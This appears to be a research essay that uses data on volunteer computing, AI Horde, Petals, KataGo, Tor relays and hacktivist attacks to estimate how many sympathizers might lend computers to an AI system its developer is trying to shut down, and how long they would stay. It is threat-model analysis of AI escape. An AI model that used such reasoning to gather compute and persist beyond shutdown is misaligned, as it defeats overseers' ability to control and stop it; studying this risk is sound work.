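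Harrison put the maximum penalty at 120 years in prison. distributedcomputing.info's *Distributed Computing Project Politics* gives 15 years, which is probably the maximum for each of the eight counts. The state also sought $415,000. Bonisteel explains that officials valued the bandwidth at 59 cents per second. At that rate, $415,000 would cover just over eight days of continuous use. The client had been on the machines since early 1999, so the state must have counted only part of the time, and the sum reflects the state's method of calculation more than any harm to the college.

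McOwen pleaded guilty in January 2002, admitting all eight felonies in open court, according to the Georgia Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Announces Plea and Sentence in State Computer Crime Case* (2002). The judge gave him a year's probation on each count, evidently served at the same time, and ordered him to pay the college $2,100 and do 80 hours of community service somewhere without access to a computer. Bonisteel adds that he would have no criminal record under Georgia's law for first offenders. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported him, thought he would very likely have won at trial because the state would have struggled to prove that he knew the software was forbidden.

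The problem was permission, not the software. In the same month that DeKalb suspended McOwen, the San Diego Supercomputer Center issued press releases about its own contribution to the same challenge. The website distributedcomputing.info told volunteers to get permission, preferably in writing, before running a client on a computer they didn't own.

The case is a reason to base estimates of willing hosts mostly on computers that sympathizers own, rather than on every computer they can use. An employee might control a room full of computers, but the employer would not have agreed to host an AI system, and could remove the software and call the police.

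### Fake projects in 2024

In the summer of 2024, criminals put BOINC on other people's computers without their knowledge. Visitors to hacked websites saw a message telling them to update their browser. The fake update installed malware and, in some cases, a copy of BOINC disguised as an ordinary system program. Two security companies investigated and published reports, Huntress' *Fake Browser Updates Lead to BOINC Volunteer Computing Software* and Arctic Wolf's *Abusing BOINC*.

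The copies of BOINC connected to two servers that imitated Rosetta@home, both of which had started on 15 June. A month later, one listed 8,453 computers and the other 1,579. The total of about 10,000 is nearly 8% of the number of active hosts in all of BOINC two years later, although some of these machines may have dropped out before the count. Neither server had sent out any jobs, and neither company could establish what the criminals wanted. Huntress suggested that they might have planned to sell access to the machines or use them to spread ransomware.

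Arctic Wolf concluded that the criminals had not exploited any vulnerability in BOINC, and called this the first known case of criminals abusing the software. They had connected a genuine client to their own project, as a volunteer might connect one to a legitimate project. Code signing could not protect the computers' owners, because the people running a fake project can sign its programs themselves. Nor could the vetted list, because the owners never saw it. The criminals' choice of name suggests that they also hoped to benefit from Rosetta@home's reputation if anyone noticed the connection.

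BOINC's administrators and users had spotted the attack by 26 June, more than a week before Huntress first saw it. Huntress then advised companies to watch for any BOINC installation, since legitimate use on business computers should be rare. Companies would probably watch at least as closely for an AI system's client software on their networks. Usually nobody monitors home computers this way.

The attack shows that deception can collect thousands of computers within a month without persuading anyone to support a cause. Because the victims did not volunteer, the 10,000 machines are not evidence that people were willing to host anything.

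### Why projects did not trust their volunteers

Projects also distrusted the volunteers' computers. Anderson describes these computers as "anonymous and untrusted", and BOINC is built on the assumption that some of them will return false results. Projects often send a job to two unrelated hosts and compare the answers. If one host in 100 always returned the same false answer, both copies of a job would go to such hosts about once in 10,000 jobs.

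Comparing results is difficult because two computers that run the same job correctly can give slightly different answers, since processors and mathematical software round numbers differently. For many programs the differences stay small, and the project can accept two results that agree within a set tolerance. In a simulation of moving molecules, however, a tiny difference can grow until the two results look nothing alike. For such programs, BOINC can send both copies of the job to computers with similar processors and operating systems, which should produce identical output.

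Cheating is also easy when a job nearly always has the same answer. Suppose a project tests whether large numbers are prime. Almost none of them are, so a volunteer could earn credit by answering "not prime" every time without doing any calculation, and two volunteers who did this would agree. To prevent this, the program can return some numbers from the middle of the calculation, which nobody can supply without doing the work.

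Projects check a host more lightly after a run of correct results, which is a kind of trust that doesn't require knowing anything about the owner. A host has to earn lighter checks separately for each version of a program, because a computer with a good processor may have a faulty graphics card.

No comparable check can keep a job secret. The client normally deletes a job's files when the job is finished, but until then the computer's owner can copy them. Running the job in a virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because the virtual machine protects only the host. Astronomers and climate scientists could usually accept this risk, but a company with customer records or unpublished designs could not. That must have limited what businesses such as Charity Engine could sell.

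An AI system would face the same problem with its sympathizers. It could check some of their work by giving the same task to two hosts and comparing the results, but it could not tell whether a host belonged to a supporter, a thief or the police. Any of them could copy what the system sent. The more confidential or essential the work was, the riskier it would be to send it to strangers, so even many willing hosts might be useful only for a limited range of work.

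### Trust in an AI system without an institution

An AI system outside its developer's control could use most of BOINC's technical safeguards, since the methods are public. But it would lack what led people to trust those safeguards without being able to check them. No university or company would answer for the software, and IBM's experts would not review it. If a job damaged a computer or broke the law, the computer's owner would have nobody to complain to.

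Sympathizers would also have trouble knowing whom they were helping. Criminals imitated Rosetta@home even though it had a public website and staff who could warn people. Anyone could claim to represent an AI system in hiding, and a signature would show only that two programs came from the same source. The first report of a fake would give other sympathizers a reason to hesitate.

Some people would still take part. Taylor's other two predictors, a sense that the project is needed and a habit of volunteering, don't depend on an institution, and a committed sympathizer could have both. People with a spare computer could also reduce their risk by keeping their own files off it, as some BOINC volunteers did. This favours people with technical skills, who already made up a large share of volunteers.

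OpenClaw shows that people will give software extensive access to their computers without an institution to reassure them. It is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers, and it began as one programmer's project and spread quickly in early 2026. Many users let it read their files and messages and run commands for them, far more access than BOINC gives a climate model. Its code is public, but probably few users have read much of it.

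However, OpenClaw's users gave the agent access so that it could do their own tasks, and they could see what it had done for them. A host would be running someone else's workloads and would see little or no benefit. OpenClaw is therefore good evidence that many people will run powerful software despite obvious security risks, but much weaker evidence that they would lend a computer to an AI system. Fear of the code would probably deter fewer potential hosts than fear of legal trouble or the lack of a personal benefit.

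## How long volunteers and their machines stay

People who trust a project enough to install its client may not keep their computers available to it. A computer switched off overnight usually comes back the next day. When a volunteer replaces a computer, the project loses a host but keeps the volunteer if they install the client on the new machine. When a volunteer quits, the project loses all of their machines. Project records show overnight gaps well, but they rarely distinguish a scrapped computer from a volunteer who quit, because in both cases the host stops contacting the server.

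### Computers that are off or busy

Several measurements support Anderson's estimate that desktops are available about 60% of the time. Kondo, Andrzejak and Anderson used a modified BOINC client to log when 112,268 computers were free to run jobs between April 2007 and February 2008 (*On Correlated Availability in Internet-Distributed Systems*, 2008). The computers were available 62% of the time on average, with a median of 67%. More than 40% of them were available at least 80% of the time, and the rest were spread almost evenly between zero and 80%.

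Anderson and Fedak, in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, measured the parts of this figure separately. They studied the 331,785 hosts that had completed work for SETI@home in the two weeks before 10 February 2006. On average, the client was running 81% of the time, and the owner's settings allowed it to compute for 84% of that, so it could compute 68% of the time. Other programs used about a tenth of the processor time in that period, leaving 61%. Anderson (2011), in *The Limits of Volunteer Computing*, gave an average of 65%.

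In 2006, 72% of these volunteers let BOINC run while they were using the computer, and only 3% restricted it to certain hours. Owners would probably allow the client less time if it noticeably slowed their games or heated the room.

The average also doesn't show how often machines stop and start. Kondo and colleagues calculated the average uninterrupted period for each host. Across hosts, these averages had a mean of 20 hours and a median of eight. Home computers were on for less of the time than office computers, but they ran about five times as long between interruptions. Between 9 pm and 6 am, availability in western and central Europe was about 20% below its daily maximum, perhaps because people switched their computers off at night. In the eastern United States, it dipped slightly during the working day instead.

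*Discovering Statistical Models of Availability in Large Distributed Systems*, by Javadi, Kondo and colleagues, extended the records to January 2009, covering about 230,000 hosts and 102 million periods of availability. The periods add up to 57,800 years, an average of about five hours each. This average is much shorter than 20 hours because a computer that starts and stops often contributes many more periods. The longest fifth of the periods contained about 90% of the available time.

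About a fifth of the hosts with enough data switched between available and unavailable at random, without a daily rhythm or a trend. Javadi and colleagues sorted these 35,686 hosts into six groups. In the largest, with two-thirds of the hosts, a computer was typically available for less than five hours and then unavailable for 13. In the steadiest group, it was available for more than five days at a time. Breaks averaged 11 to 18 hours in every group, so the groups differed mainly in how long computers stayed available between breaks. Gamma distributions fitted the available periods in five of the groups, and a Weibull distribution fitted those in the largest. A hyper-exponential distribution, which mixes several kinds of break with different typical lengths, best fitted the breaks.

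These interruptions are one reason home computers are poorly suited to synchronized work. If ten computers are each available 62% of the time, independently of each other, all ten are available together less than 1% of the time. Kondo and colleagues simulated a program whose parts had to wait for each other every ten minutes. The program used 300 computers chosen for high past availability, but one of them was almost always off during the simulated week and delayed all the others. An AI system that needed many home computers to work in sync would have the same problem even if none of its sympathizers had quit.

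### How long a host lasts

A host's lifetime is the time between its first and last contact with the project. Anderson and Fedak found a mean of 91 days among hosts that had not contacted SETI@home for at least a month. They point out that this is too low, because it leaves out every host that was still active. The records were also too short to show long lifetimes, because SETI@home had moved to BOINC only over the previous two years.

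Heien, Kondo and Anderson (2010), in *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts*, had better data, covering 2.7 million SETI@home hosts between January 2006 and September 2010. The mean host lifetime was 192 days and the median was 71. They left out hosts that joined in the last two months, which could not have lasted long by the end of the study. But they counted hosts still active at the end as having left on the day of their last contact, so the true mean was probably somewhat higher.

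The mean is so far above the median because a minority of hosts lasted for years. Heien and colleagues described this pattern with a Weibull distribution. Its survival curve gives the share of hosts still taking part *t* days after they joined:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*a*)^*k*)

The scale *a* is the time by which 63% of hosts have left, which was 135 days for SETI@home. The shape *k* determines how the risk of leaving changes with time. The risk is constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is above 1 (as it does for machine parts that wear out), and falls if *k* is below 1. SETI@home's *k* was 0.58, so hosts became less likely to leave the longer they stayed. On this curve, hosts leave at a rate of about 3.4% a day at the end of the first day, 0.8% a day after a month and 0.3% a day after a year.

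The fitted curve implies a median lifetime of 72 days, almost exactly the measured median, and a mean of 213 days, about 10% above the measured mean. The study ended too early to record some long lifetimes, which could explain the difference.

Suppose *N*(0) hosts all join on the same day and nobody joins later. After *t* days, the expected number remaining is

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0)*S*(*t*)

This formula is right for a sudden wave of new volunteers, but it underestimates how many hosts will stay with a project that has been running for years, because such a project has accumulated long-lasting hosts that are less likely to leave soon. If newcomers had joined at a steady rate and then stopped coming, the share of hosts remaining after *t* days would be the area under the survival curve beyond *t*, divided by the total area. The table below applies both calculations to SETI@home's fitted curve.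 For comparison, the middle column assumes a constant rate of leaving with the same median.

| Time | New hosts remaining, SETI@home's curve | New hosts remaining, constant rate | Established hosts remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 66% | 75% | 89% |
| 6 months | 30% | 17% | 58% |
| 1 year | 17% | 3% | 38% |
| 2 years | 7% | 0.1% | 19% |

A new host has a 17% chance of lasting a year, but one that has lasted a year has a 41% chance of lasting another.

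The risk that a volunteer leaves could fall over time for two reasons. Volunteers may become more attached to a project the longer they take part, or the newcomers may include both people who were only curious and people who meant to stay. In the second case, the curious leave first, so the average risk falls even though nobody's commitment has changed. The fitted curve is consistent with both explanations, but the difference matters for an AI system. If the curve reflects a mixture, a group of only committed sympathizers might lose few hosts even in the first weeks, while a group that joined out of curiosity after a news story might lose most of its hosts and never develop much of a long-term core.

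The curve also describes ordinary departures, when volunteers left at different times for their own reasons. It would not predict how many hosts would leave if an arrest or a police warning frightened many of them at once.

Heien and colleagues also found that hosts created more recently had shorter lifetimes, and so did those with faster processors and more memory. They could not explain the second finding, but the length of the study may partly explain it. A computer that joined in September 2009 could have a recorded lifetime of at most a year, while one that joined in 2006 could have more than four, and the newer computers were also faster. The data are therefore weak evidence that owners of powerful machines are less patient.

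### Arrivals, departures and a worked example

A project can keep the same size for years while most of its members change. If *r* hosts arrive each day and stay for *L* days on average, the steady population is

*N* = *rL*

Anderson and Fedak use this rule to estimate a project's capacity. With 100 arrivals a day and a mean stay of 50 days, for example, the population settles at 5,000. Doubling either number doubles the population, so a project that can't attract more people can still grow if people stay longer.

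The rule can also be used to check the measured lifetimes. Heien and colleagues report between 300,000 and 350,000 active hosts throughout their study. (This is more than the 235,000 computers reported for May 2009, probably because they counted a host as active from its first contact to its last, even if it was silent for weeks in between.) If about 325,000 of the 2.7 million hosts were already there at the start, the others arrived at about 1,400 a day. Dividing 325,000 by 1,400 gives a mean stay of about 230 days, reasonably close to the measured 192 and the fitted 213. A mean stay of only 91 days would have required more than 3,500 arrivals a day.

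The same calculation is less reliable for people. According to The Christian Science Monitor, five million people had signed up for SETI@home in its first ten years, and 140,000 were taking part at the end. Five million sign-ups in ten years is about 1,370 a day, so

*L* = 140,000 / 1,370 ≈ 102 days

This assumes that people signed up at a constant rate, but more than a million did so in the first three months. Guinness World Records had counted 4.32 million users by March 2003, which leaves only about 680,000 sign-ups for the next six years, or roughly 300 a day. At that rate, the mean stay would be about 460 days.

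The second result is probably too high. Some of the 140,000 had joined during the early rush, so later arrivals alone did not sustain that number. The total of five million is also a round figure, and an error of 100,000 would change the result by two months or more. The mean stay was probably between 102 and 460 days. Both figures include people who signed up but never ran the client, counted as stays of zero days, so volunteers who did run it stayed longer on average.

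### Replaced machines and people who quit

Many of the hosts that disappeared seem to have belonged to people who kept volunteering. SETI@home gained about 1,400 new hosts a day between 2006 and 2010, but only about 300 new accounts a day in roughly the same period. Users in Anderson and Fedak's data had an average of 1.76 hosts each. If newcomers brought that many, they accounted for a little over 500 of the new hosts a day, and the other 900 or so must have come from people who already had an account, including some who had left and come back.

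Some of these volunteers had bought new computers. Heien and colleagues found that the share of hosts with a Pentium 4 processor fell from 37% in 2006 to 16% in 2010, or by about 19% a year. But computers last for several years, so replacing them can't explain a median host lifetime of 71 days. Other volunteers probably reinstalled or reset the client. Anderson and Fedak note that a reset ends one host record and starts another, even though the computer is the same. Host lifetimes therefore understate how long people stay, and perhaps how long computers do.

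Strasser and colleagues found that fewer than half of citizen science volunteers were still active after a year. The 17% of SETI@home hosts that lasted that long is consistent with this, but retention across citizen science could be well above 17%, and their figure covers many other activities too.

A project can still lose volunteers when they replace their computers. In 2006, 73% of SETI@home's users had only one host. When that computer wore out, the volunteer had to install the client again and, as with the move to BOINC, some would not have bothered. The two largest donors had 2,987 and 1,783 hosts, so either one could have removed more than a thousand machines in a day by changing their mind or job.

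Many volunteers could also lose access to machines they didn't own. Of the hosts whose location was known in 2006, a quarter were at work or school. Even a committed volunteer would lose those hosts after changing jobs or graduating. An AI system's sympathizers would keep their own computers when they changed jobs, which is another reason to leave employers' machines out of an estimate.

### Heat, outages and loss of interest

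Nobody in these studies was asked why they had left, and former volunteers are hard to survey, so any explanation has to come from the people who ran the projects and from the records.

Anderson tried to address complaints about heat and noise through the software. BOINC has a setting that switches the computing on and off at short intervals, so the processor does less work and stays cooler. A volunteer who finds the fan annoying can contribute less instead of quitting. Volunteers who don't know about the setting, or don't want to look for it, may find it easier to uninstall the client.

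Anderson and Fedak's record of host arrivals has gaps when SETI@home's servers were down and jumps after publicity. At 1,400 arrivals a day, a project would lose up to 9,800 new hosts in a week's outage, or about 3% of a population of 325,000, though some of those people would presumably try again later. Existing hosts resume by themselves, so an outage mainly drives away people who watch closely enough to notice it.

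Loss of interest is probably the most common reason for leaving and the hardest to measure. The steep early losses suggest that many people tried the client, saw what it did and removed it within weeks. People who keep it longer can leave it running for years out of inertia, so a host may disappear long after its owner lost interest.

### Jobs that take months

Climateprediction.net depended on its volunteers' patience more than most projects did, because its climate simulations needed several months of processor time on a typical computer. On a computer available 60% of the time, a job needing three months of processor time takes about five months. If the project's hosts had followed SETI@home's survival curve, only about a third of new hosts would have stayed long enough to finish such a job, compared with two-thirds of those that had already taken part for a year.

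Anderson attributes the unfinished jobs both to hosts leaving and to "user impatience". BOINC's developers responded by letting a job upload intermediate results while it was running, so the scientists could use part of a simulation even if the volunteer never finished it. Anderson adds that volunteers received partial credit along the way, which gave them some sign of progress.

The "Super-Crunchers" that Darch and Carusi identified help to explain how the project got such long jobs finished, because some of their computers ran day and night. A computer that runs constantly finishes a job needing three months of computing time in three months, so its owner has less time to lose interest than someone whose computer runs for only part of the day. Long jobs probably made the project more dependent on these people, because casual volunteers were more likely to leave before finishing a job.

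An AI system could divide some of its work into short jobs, so it would lose little of that work when a host left. If it relied on a host to keep a particular copy running or to store something for months, it would be vulnerable to departures, like Climateprediction.net.

### A year's electricity for a graphics card

Most of the computers in these lifetime figures cost relatively little to run. When BOINC began recording graphics processors in September 2009, 12.7% of SETI@home's active hosts had one, and a year later 23.8% did. An AI model on a home computer would usually need a powerful graphics card, which uses far more electricity than an ordinary PC's processor.

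The yearly cost is

cost = power in kilowatts × 8,760 hours × share of the time in use × price per kilowatt-hour

Suppose a card draws 300 watts when fully loaded and the household pays 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price used earlier for an ordinary desktop. Running all year, the card uses 2,628 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $526. At 60% availability, the electricity costs $315. A household that pays 40 cents would spend twice as much, and the rest of the computer adds to the bill.

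The card also releases nearly all of that energy as heat, about as much as a small electric heater. Anderson points out that in a cool climate this heat can offset the energy needed for heating. The owner saves the full amount only if they would otherwise use an ordinary electric heater. In summer the heat is a nuisance or makes the air conditioning work harder.

Few volunteers would spend $315 before finding out whether they wanted to continue. Over the median SETI@home lifetime of 71 days, the same card would cost about $61. The expense would matter most to hosts who had stayed for several months, the group least likely to leave SETI@home. A committed sympathizer might accept it as a donation, but SETI@home's survival curve probably overestimates how long people would stay if they had to pay this much and were no more committed than its volunteers were.

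## Unpaid hosts of AI models and of legally risky software

Several projects ask volunteers to run AI models for strangers on their own graphics cards. They attract tens or hundreds of hosts, while BOINC and Folding@home attracted hundreds of thousands at their peaks. These projects carry little legal risk, so evidence about risk has to come from people who relay strangers' internet traffic through the Tor network and people who lent their computers to online attacks in 2010 and 2022.

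### AI Horde

A programmer who goes by db0 launched AI Horde in September 2022. Anyone can request an image or text for free, and a central server passes the request to a volunteer's computer. The project's *What is the AI-Horde?* compares this to SETI@home and Folding@home. db0 told a prospective volunteer that each request goes to a single computer, so hosts can only offer models that fit on their own hardware.

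dbzer0's *AI Horde to receive NLNet grant!*, a page from db0's blog, reports about 84 million images and 30 million texts in the first year. Very few machines produced them. In a 2023 post inviting people to join, db0 counted "close to 100 workers", the project's name for hosts. That summer they made about 300,000 images a day. Even if all 100 were making images, each one produced 3,000 a day, or one every 29 seconds around the clock. These were evidently good graphics cards that ran most of the time, unlike the typical BOINC host.

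At one point in early 2026, 38 text workers (machines that generate text) were online. That count leaves out the machines that generate images, so it doesn't show whether the project has grown or shrunk since 2023. Most of the text workers had gaming cards or were Apple computers, which are far too small to run the largest models.

Early in 2023, dbzer0 wrote that a host needed at least a mid-range graphics card, which most people could not provide. To let more people take part, dbzer0 added lighter jobs, such as writing captions for images, that an ordinary processor could handle. The count of about 100 hosts dates from after this change. It may leave out hosts that did only the lighter jobs. If it includes them, few owners of ordinary PCs joined, and hardware was not the only thing keeping people away.

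Hosts earn points called kudos. According to AI Horde's *Kudos*, a host receives the value assigned to each job it completes, plus a small amount for every ten minutes online. People with more kudos move up the queue when they make their own requests, but they can't buy or sell the points. This is a weak incentive, because anyone with a graphics card good enough to earn many kudos can make pictures at home without queueing, while the people who would gain most from priority can't host. Some users still cheated to get kudos. According to dbzer0's *State of the AI Horde* (2023), when the project offered kudos for rating images, people quickly wrote bots that gave random ratings.

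One of the developers estimated that at least tens of thousands of people had gained access to AI through the project. If 20,000 people had used it, there was one host online for every 200 users. So few were hosting even though all of them had benefited from volunteers' computers and knew that the project needed more, which suggests that people who like a system won't necessarily host it.

Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, was also a large donor to AI Horde for a while. It lent the project graphics cards but had withdrawn them by the time of dbzer0's report for May 2023. Monthly output fell from about 12 million images that spring to about 10 million in July, probably in part because new features slowed image generation. Losing the donor therefore reduced output by at most about a sixth.

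The project depended much more on db0, for whom it had become almost a second full-time job. Donations did not keep up with server costs, and several developers left before the project received a grant from NLnet, a foundation that funds open software. A capable AI system might do db0's work itself, so its hosts would not depend on one overworked organizer.

### Petals and shared training runs

Petals lets volunteers run a model that is too large for any one of their computers. According to *Petals* (2022), each host stores as many of the model's blocks as its graphics card can hold, and a request travels from host to host until it has passed through all the blocks. A model with about 175 billion parameters needs more than 350 gigabytes of memory, according to *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023). That would fill 15 gaming cards with 24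 gigabytes each.

The model stops working if any of its blocks has no host online. If each card were available 60% of the time, independently of the others, the 15 sets of blocks would need about six hosts each, or 90 cards in total, to keep the model complete 94% of the time. Petals would need roughly as many hosts for one large model as AI Horde had in total.

Petals was also slow. According to *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), it reached up to six tokens, or word fragments, per second with a 70-billion-parameter model, which is fast enough for a conversation but tedious for long tasks. Volunteers helped keep the public network running continuously, but interest seems to have faded after 2023, as better models that fit on a single graphics card became available.

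Petals builds on Hivemind, software designed for training very large models on thousands of volunteers' machines. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* points out that Hivemind offers no incentive to take part and that anyone may take the finished model. The best-known runs have been far smaller than Hivemind was designed for. In one, about 40 volunteers helped train a Bengali language model in 2021. Many of them were Bengali speakers, who presumably wanted such a model.

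In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, with 30 contributors and at most 14 machines at once. Each machine had eight of Nvidia's data-centre cards, which hardly anyone keeps at home, and several of the contributors were companies. The run shows that organizations will lend expensive hardware to an open project, but it doesn't show how many private owners would do the same.

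### Training chess and Go programs

Chess and Go projects have attracted more volunteers. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind described AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself. DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips and did not release the program. According to Leela Chess Zero (2018), the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto estimated that his computer would need about 1,700 years to generate as many games as DeepMind had. He started Leela Zero, a project in which volunteers generated games of Go, and Gary Linscott adapted it for chess.

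Any graphics card could help, and even a weak computer might add 100 games a day. Everyone got a strong program to play against and study with, whether or not they had volunteered.

Leela Chess Zero had 500 or 600 contributors at times during 2018, but only about 150 by October. Two very large donors had also stopped. At their most active, they had together supplied one or two million games a day, using hardware such as 100 data-centre cards. This is plausible, because the project estimated that one such card could produce about 15,000 games a day. The remaining 150 contributors produced about 600,000 games a day, or about 4,000 each. If the other contributors had supplied about the same total before the two donors left, the two donors had been producing between 60% and 80% of the games.

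Leela Zero lost volunteers after it succeeded. In the forum thread *Leela Zero has less and less people helping to train* (July 2020), one member counted fewer than 50 clients, and another put the output at 2,500 to 3,500 games a day, down from an average of about 22,000 over the first two and a half years. Pascutto had wanted to stop in 2019 because the project had met his goals, but some volunteers persuaded him to continue. By 2020 a newer program, KataGo, was probably stronger and had more features that Go players wanted.

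Forum member ez4u had left his PC running at night for a couple of years because it made him feel good, even though his hardware was weak. He now used only KataGo. A volunteer with the same username was among KataGo's 15 largest contributors in one week of autumn 2026, so he probably started hosting again for the better program. An AI system could lose hosts in the same way if a rival offered a better model, and they might not return.

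KataGo has the best current figures. Its public training run began in November 2020. By April 2024, it had recorded 1,092 contributors, 43 of whom had been active in the past week. By autumn 2026, it had recorded 1,520, with 62 active in the past week. The number of weekly contributors grew by 44% between those dates, while BOINC kept shrinking.

Those totals also allow a rough estimate of how long people stay. About 14 new contributors arrived per month between the two dates, and about 52 were active in an average week. Dividing 52 by 14 gives a mean stay of nearly four months, towards the lower end of the estimates for SETI@home's users. The true figure is probably higher because a weekly count misses people who take part only occasionally.

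KataGo has required its volunteers to install new versions at least six times since 2022, most recently in September 2026. SETI@home lost about two in five of its volunteers after a single software change. KataGo's volunteers follow the project closely and often use the program themselves, so they have reasons to install the updates. A small group with a strong interest seems to tolerate more work than a large group attracted by news coverage.

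The run still depends on a few people. The top 15 contributors, 1% of everyone who has taken part, produced 63% of the training data. In the autumn week, one of the 62 volunteers supplied 38% of that week's data, and the top 15 supplied 92%. Work was less concentrated even at SETI@home.

| Project | Hardware needed | Hosts or contributors | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Horde | Mid-range graphics card for most jobs | Close to 100 online | 2023 |
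| AI Horde, text | Card large enough for the chosen model | 38 online | Early 2026 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Eight data-centre cards | 14 machines at once | 2024 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Any graphics card | 500 to 600 | Peak in 2018 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Any graphics card | About 150 | October 2018 |
| Leela Zero | Any graphics card | Fewer than 50 | July 2020 |
| KataGo | Any graphics card | 43 in a week | April 2024 |
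| KataGo | Any graphics card | 62 in a week | Autumn 2026 |

### Tor relays

Tor hides who is visiting a website by sending the traffic through three relays, which are computers that volunteers run. The website receives only the IP address of the last one, the exit relay. If someone uses Tor to send a threat or download illegal images, police who trace the address find the exit relay's operator. The other two relays pass along encrypted traffic and rarely attract complaints.

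A Tor relay runs on a modest computer with a good connection and needs no graphics card. According to Tor's own statistics, the network has had between about 6,000 and 9,000 relays for most of the time since 2015, including roughly 1,000 to 2,500 exits. It has kept its size over a decade in which BOINC lost most of its users. At least two million people use Tor on a typical day, or about 300 for every relay, which is close to the ratio at AI Horde.

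Tor has fewer operators than relays because one person or group can run many relays. In 2020 a security researcher known as nusenu found that a single group controlled almost a quarter of Tor's exit capacity. The group wanted to interfere with users' traffic, so its relays were not evidence of support for Tor.

Few Tor relays are exits, although the Tor Project has wanted more of them for years. Operators have good reasons to avoid running them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation considers exit relays legal in the United States but advises against running one at home because police might seize the computer. Most exits are in data centres, and nonprofit associations run many of them. An association can answer complaints and pay a lawyer more easily than a person with a spare PC can.

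A few operators have faced serious legal trouble. Austrian police searched William Weber's home in 2012 after someone sent images of child abuse through one of his exit relays. In 2014 a court convicted him as an accomplice and gave him a suspended sentence. In 2017 Russia arrested Dmitry Bogatov, a mathematics teacher, over posts that came from his relay's address and called for unrest. He spent months in jail and under house arrest before the authorities dropped the case. Seattle police searched the home of another operator, David Robinson, in 2016 but did not arrest him.

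Such cases are rare compared with the number of exit relays, and they have not driven away many operators. After Bogatov's arrest, some supporters named relays after him. Tor's operators belong to an organized community, and most can truthfully say they provide a lawful service. People hosting an AI system that its developer was trying to shut down would have a much weaker defence.

### Attacks for a cause

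Thousands of people who took part in the attacks of December 2010 had no such defence. PayPal, Visa and MasterCard had stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret US diplomatic cables. Anonymous, a loose movement of online activists, called on supporters to help knock the companies' websites offline. Participants ran a program on their home computers for a few hours, and many seem not to have realized that the companies could identify them.

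In *We Are Anonymous* (2012), the journalist Parmy Olson writes that about 4,500 volunteers joined the main attack on PayPal, but she attributes most of its effect to one or two people who controlled large networks of hijacked computers. As at Leela Chess Zero, a couple of participants mattered more than the crowd, but here they used other people's computers without consent.

The attacks lasted about a week, and Dutch police arrested a 16-year-old before they ended. On 27 January 2011, British police arrested five people and the FBI announced more than 40 searches across the United States. US prosecutors later charged 14 people over the attack on PayPal. Most of those who pleaded guilty received a minor conviction and had to pay the company about $5,600 each. A British court sentenced an organizer, Christopher Weatherhead, to 18 months in prison.

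The 14 defendants were about 0.3% of Olson's 4,500, and the American searches covered about 1%. Volunteers were unlikely to face charges, but the risk was high for something that took an evening and achieved little. The crowd had already dispersed when the arrests began, so it is hard to say how many people the arrests deterred. They did not prevent a new crowd from forming. When the US government shut down the file-sharing site Megaupload in January 2012, Anonymous claimed that 5,635 people took part in its response. Nobody has confirmed that number, and some of those people may not have known they were taking part.

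The IT Army of Ukraine had government backing. Two days after Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, invited volunteers around the world to join attacks on Russian websites. The group's channel on the messaging service Telegram gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. Many must have been journalists, Russian observers or people who only wanted to follow events, so certainly fewer ran any software. By early 2023, about a third of the subscribers had left.

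Activity seems to have dropped sooner than that. In *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, Vu and colleagues (2022) studied attacks by amateur hackers on both sides, along with the IT Army's announcements and the replies to them. They found that attacks rose sharply after the invasion, but that interest had clearly faded within a few weeks. The IT Army kept going with a smaller group and was still claiming attacks years later.

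Fear of arrest probably explains little of this decline. Joining the attacks remained illegal in many volunteers' countries, but Western governments sympathized with Ukraine and did not visibly pursue participants. Most people lost interest even though the war continued and the cause remained popular. An AI system's hosts could also lose interest before police had arrested any of them. However, a host can keep participating without doing anything, while many of the IT Army's volunteers had to keep responding to new targets.

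### Adjusting for hardware and legal risk

These cases suggest two reasons to lower any estimate of how many people could lend a computer. The first is that many volunteers lack suitable hardware. Folding@home had an estimated 6,400 graphics cards and 22,000 processors in October 2025, so at most about 30% of its hosts were using a card. Many of those cards would be too small for a useful AI model, and Folding@home attracts people who own good hardware, so 30% is a generous upper limit on the share of willing people who could host one.

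The figure for AI Horde is lower. Its roughly 100 hosts equal 5% to 7% of the active users at LHC@home or NumberFields@home, two BOINC projects that also get little publicity. KataGo's 62 weekly contributors equal 3% or 4%. Both comparisons exaggerate the effect of hardware, since AI Horde and KataGo counted over a day or a week at most, while BOINC's statistics usually cover about a month. AI Horde and KataGo also appeal to people with different interests than the BOINC projects do, and neither has a famous institution behind it. A reasonable range is 5% to 30%, with 10% as a fair working figure.

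This deduction applies only to hosts that run the model itself. An AI system might also have jobs for ordinary PCs, although AI Horde's lighter jobs apparently attracted few people. The system would lose a much smaller share of its computing power than of its hosts, because owners of powerful graphics cards supply most of the capacity.

The effect of legal risk is harder to measure. About 15 to 30% of Tor relays are exit relays, which suggests that a known but modest risk deters most people who are willing to run a relay. The share of individuals willing to run an exit could be higher than this, because some operators would run one if their internet provider allowed it. It could also be well below 15%, because large groups run many of the exits.

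Sympathizers hosting an AI system at home would have no association to answer complaints for them, and the authorities would probably treat the hosting itself as the offence. But Anonymous attracted thousands of people before the arrests began, so legal risk should deter fewer hosts while it still seems remote. About 30% of otherwise willing hosts might take part then. After police searches of homes had been reported in the news, 5 to 10% seems more likely, though that range is a judgement and none of the cases here provides a direct measurement.

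Warnings could have a large effect even without many arrests. An exit relay's operator can point to years of legal advice that running one is lawful, but a host who had received an official letter saying that hosting the AI system was unlawful could no longer claim not to have known. Those who continued would tend to be the most committed, including some of the people best able to protect themselves.

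## How many people might host an AI system, and for how long

Before sympathizers can host an AI system, they have to hear that it wants computers. They then have to decide to help, own a machine that can do the work and accept the legal risk. Some people drop out at each step, so the number of hosts at the start is a product:

starting hosts = sympathizers × share who hear the request × conversion rate × share with suitable hardware × share who accept the legal risk

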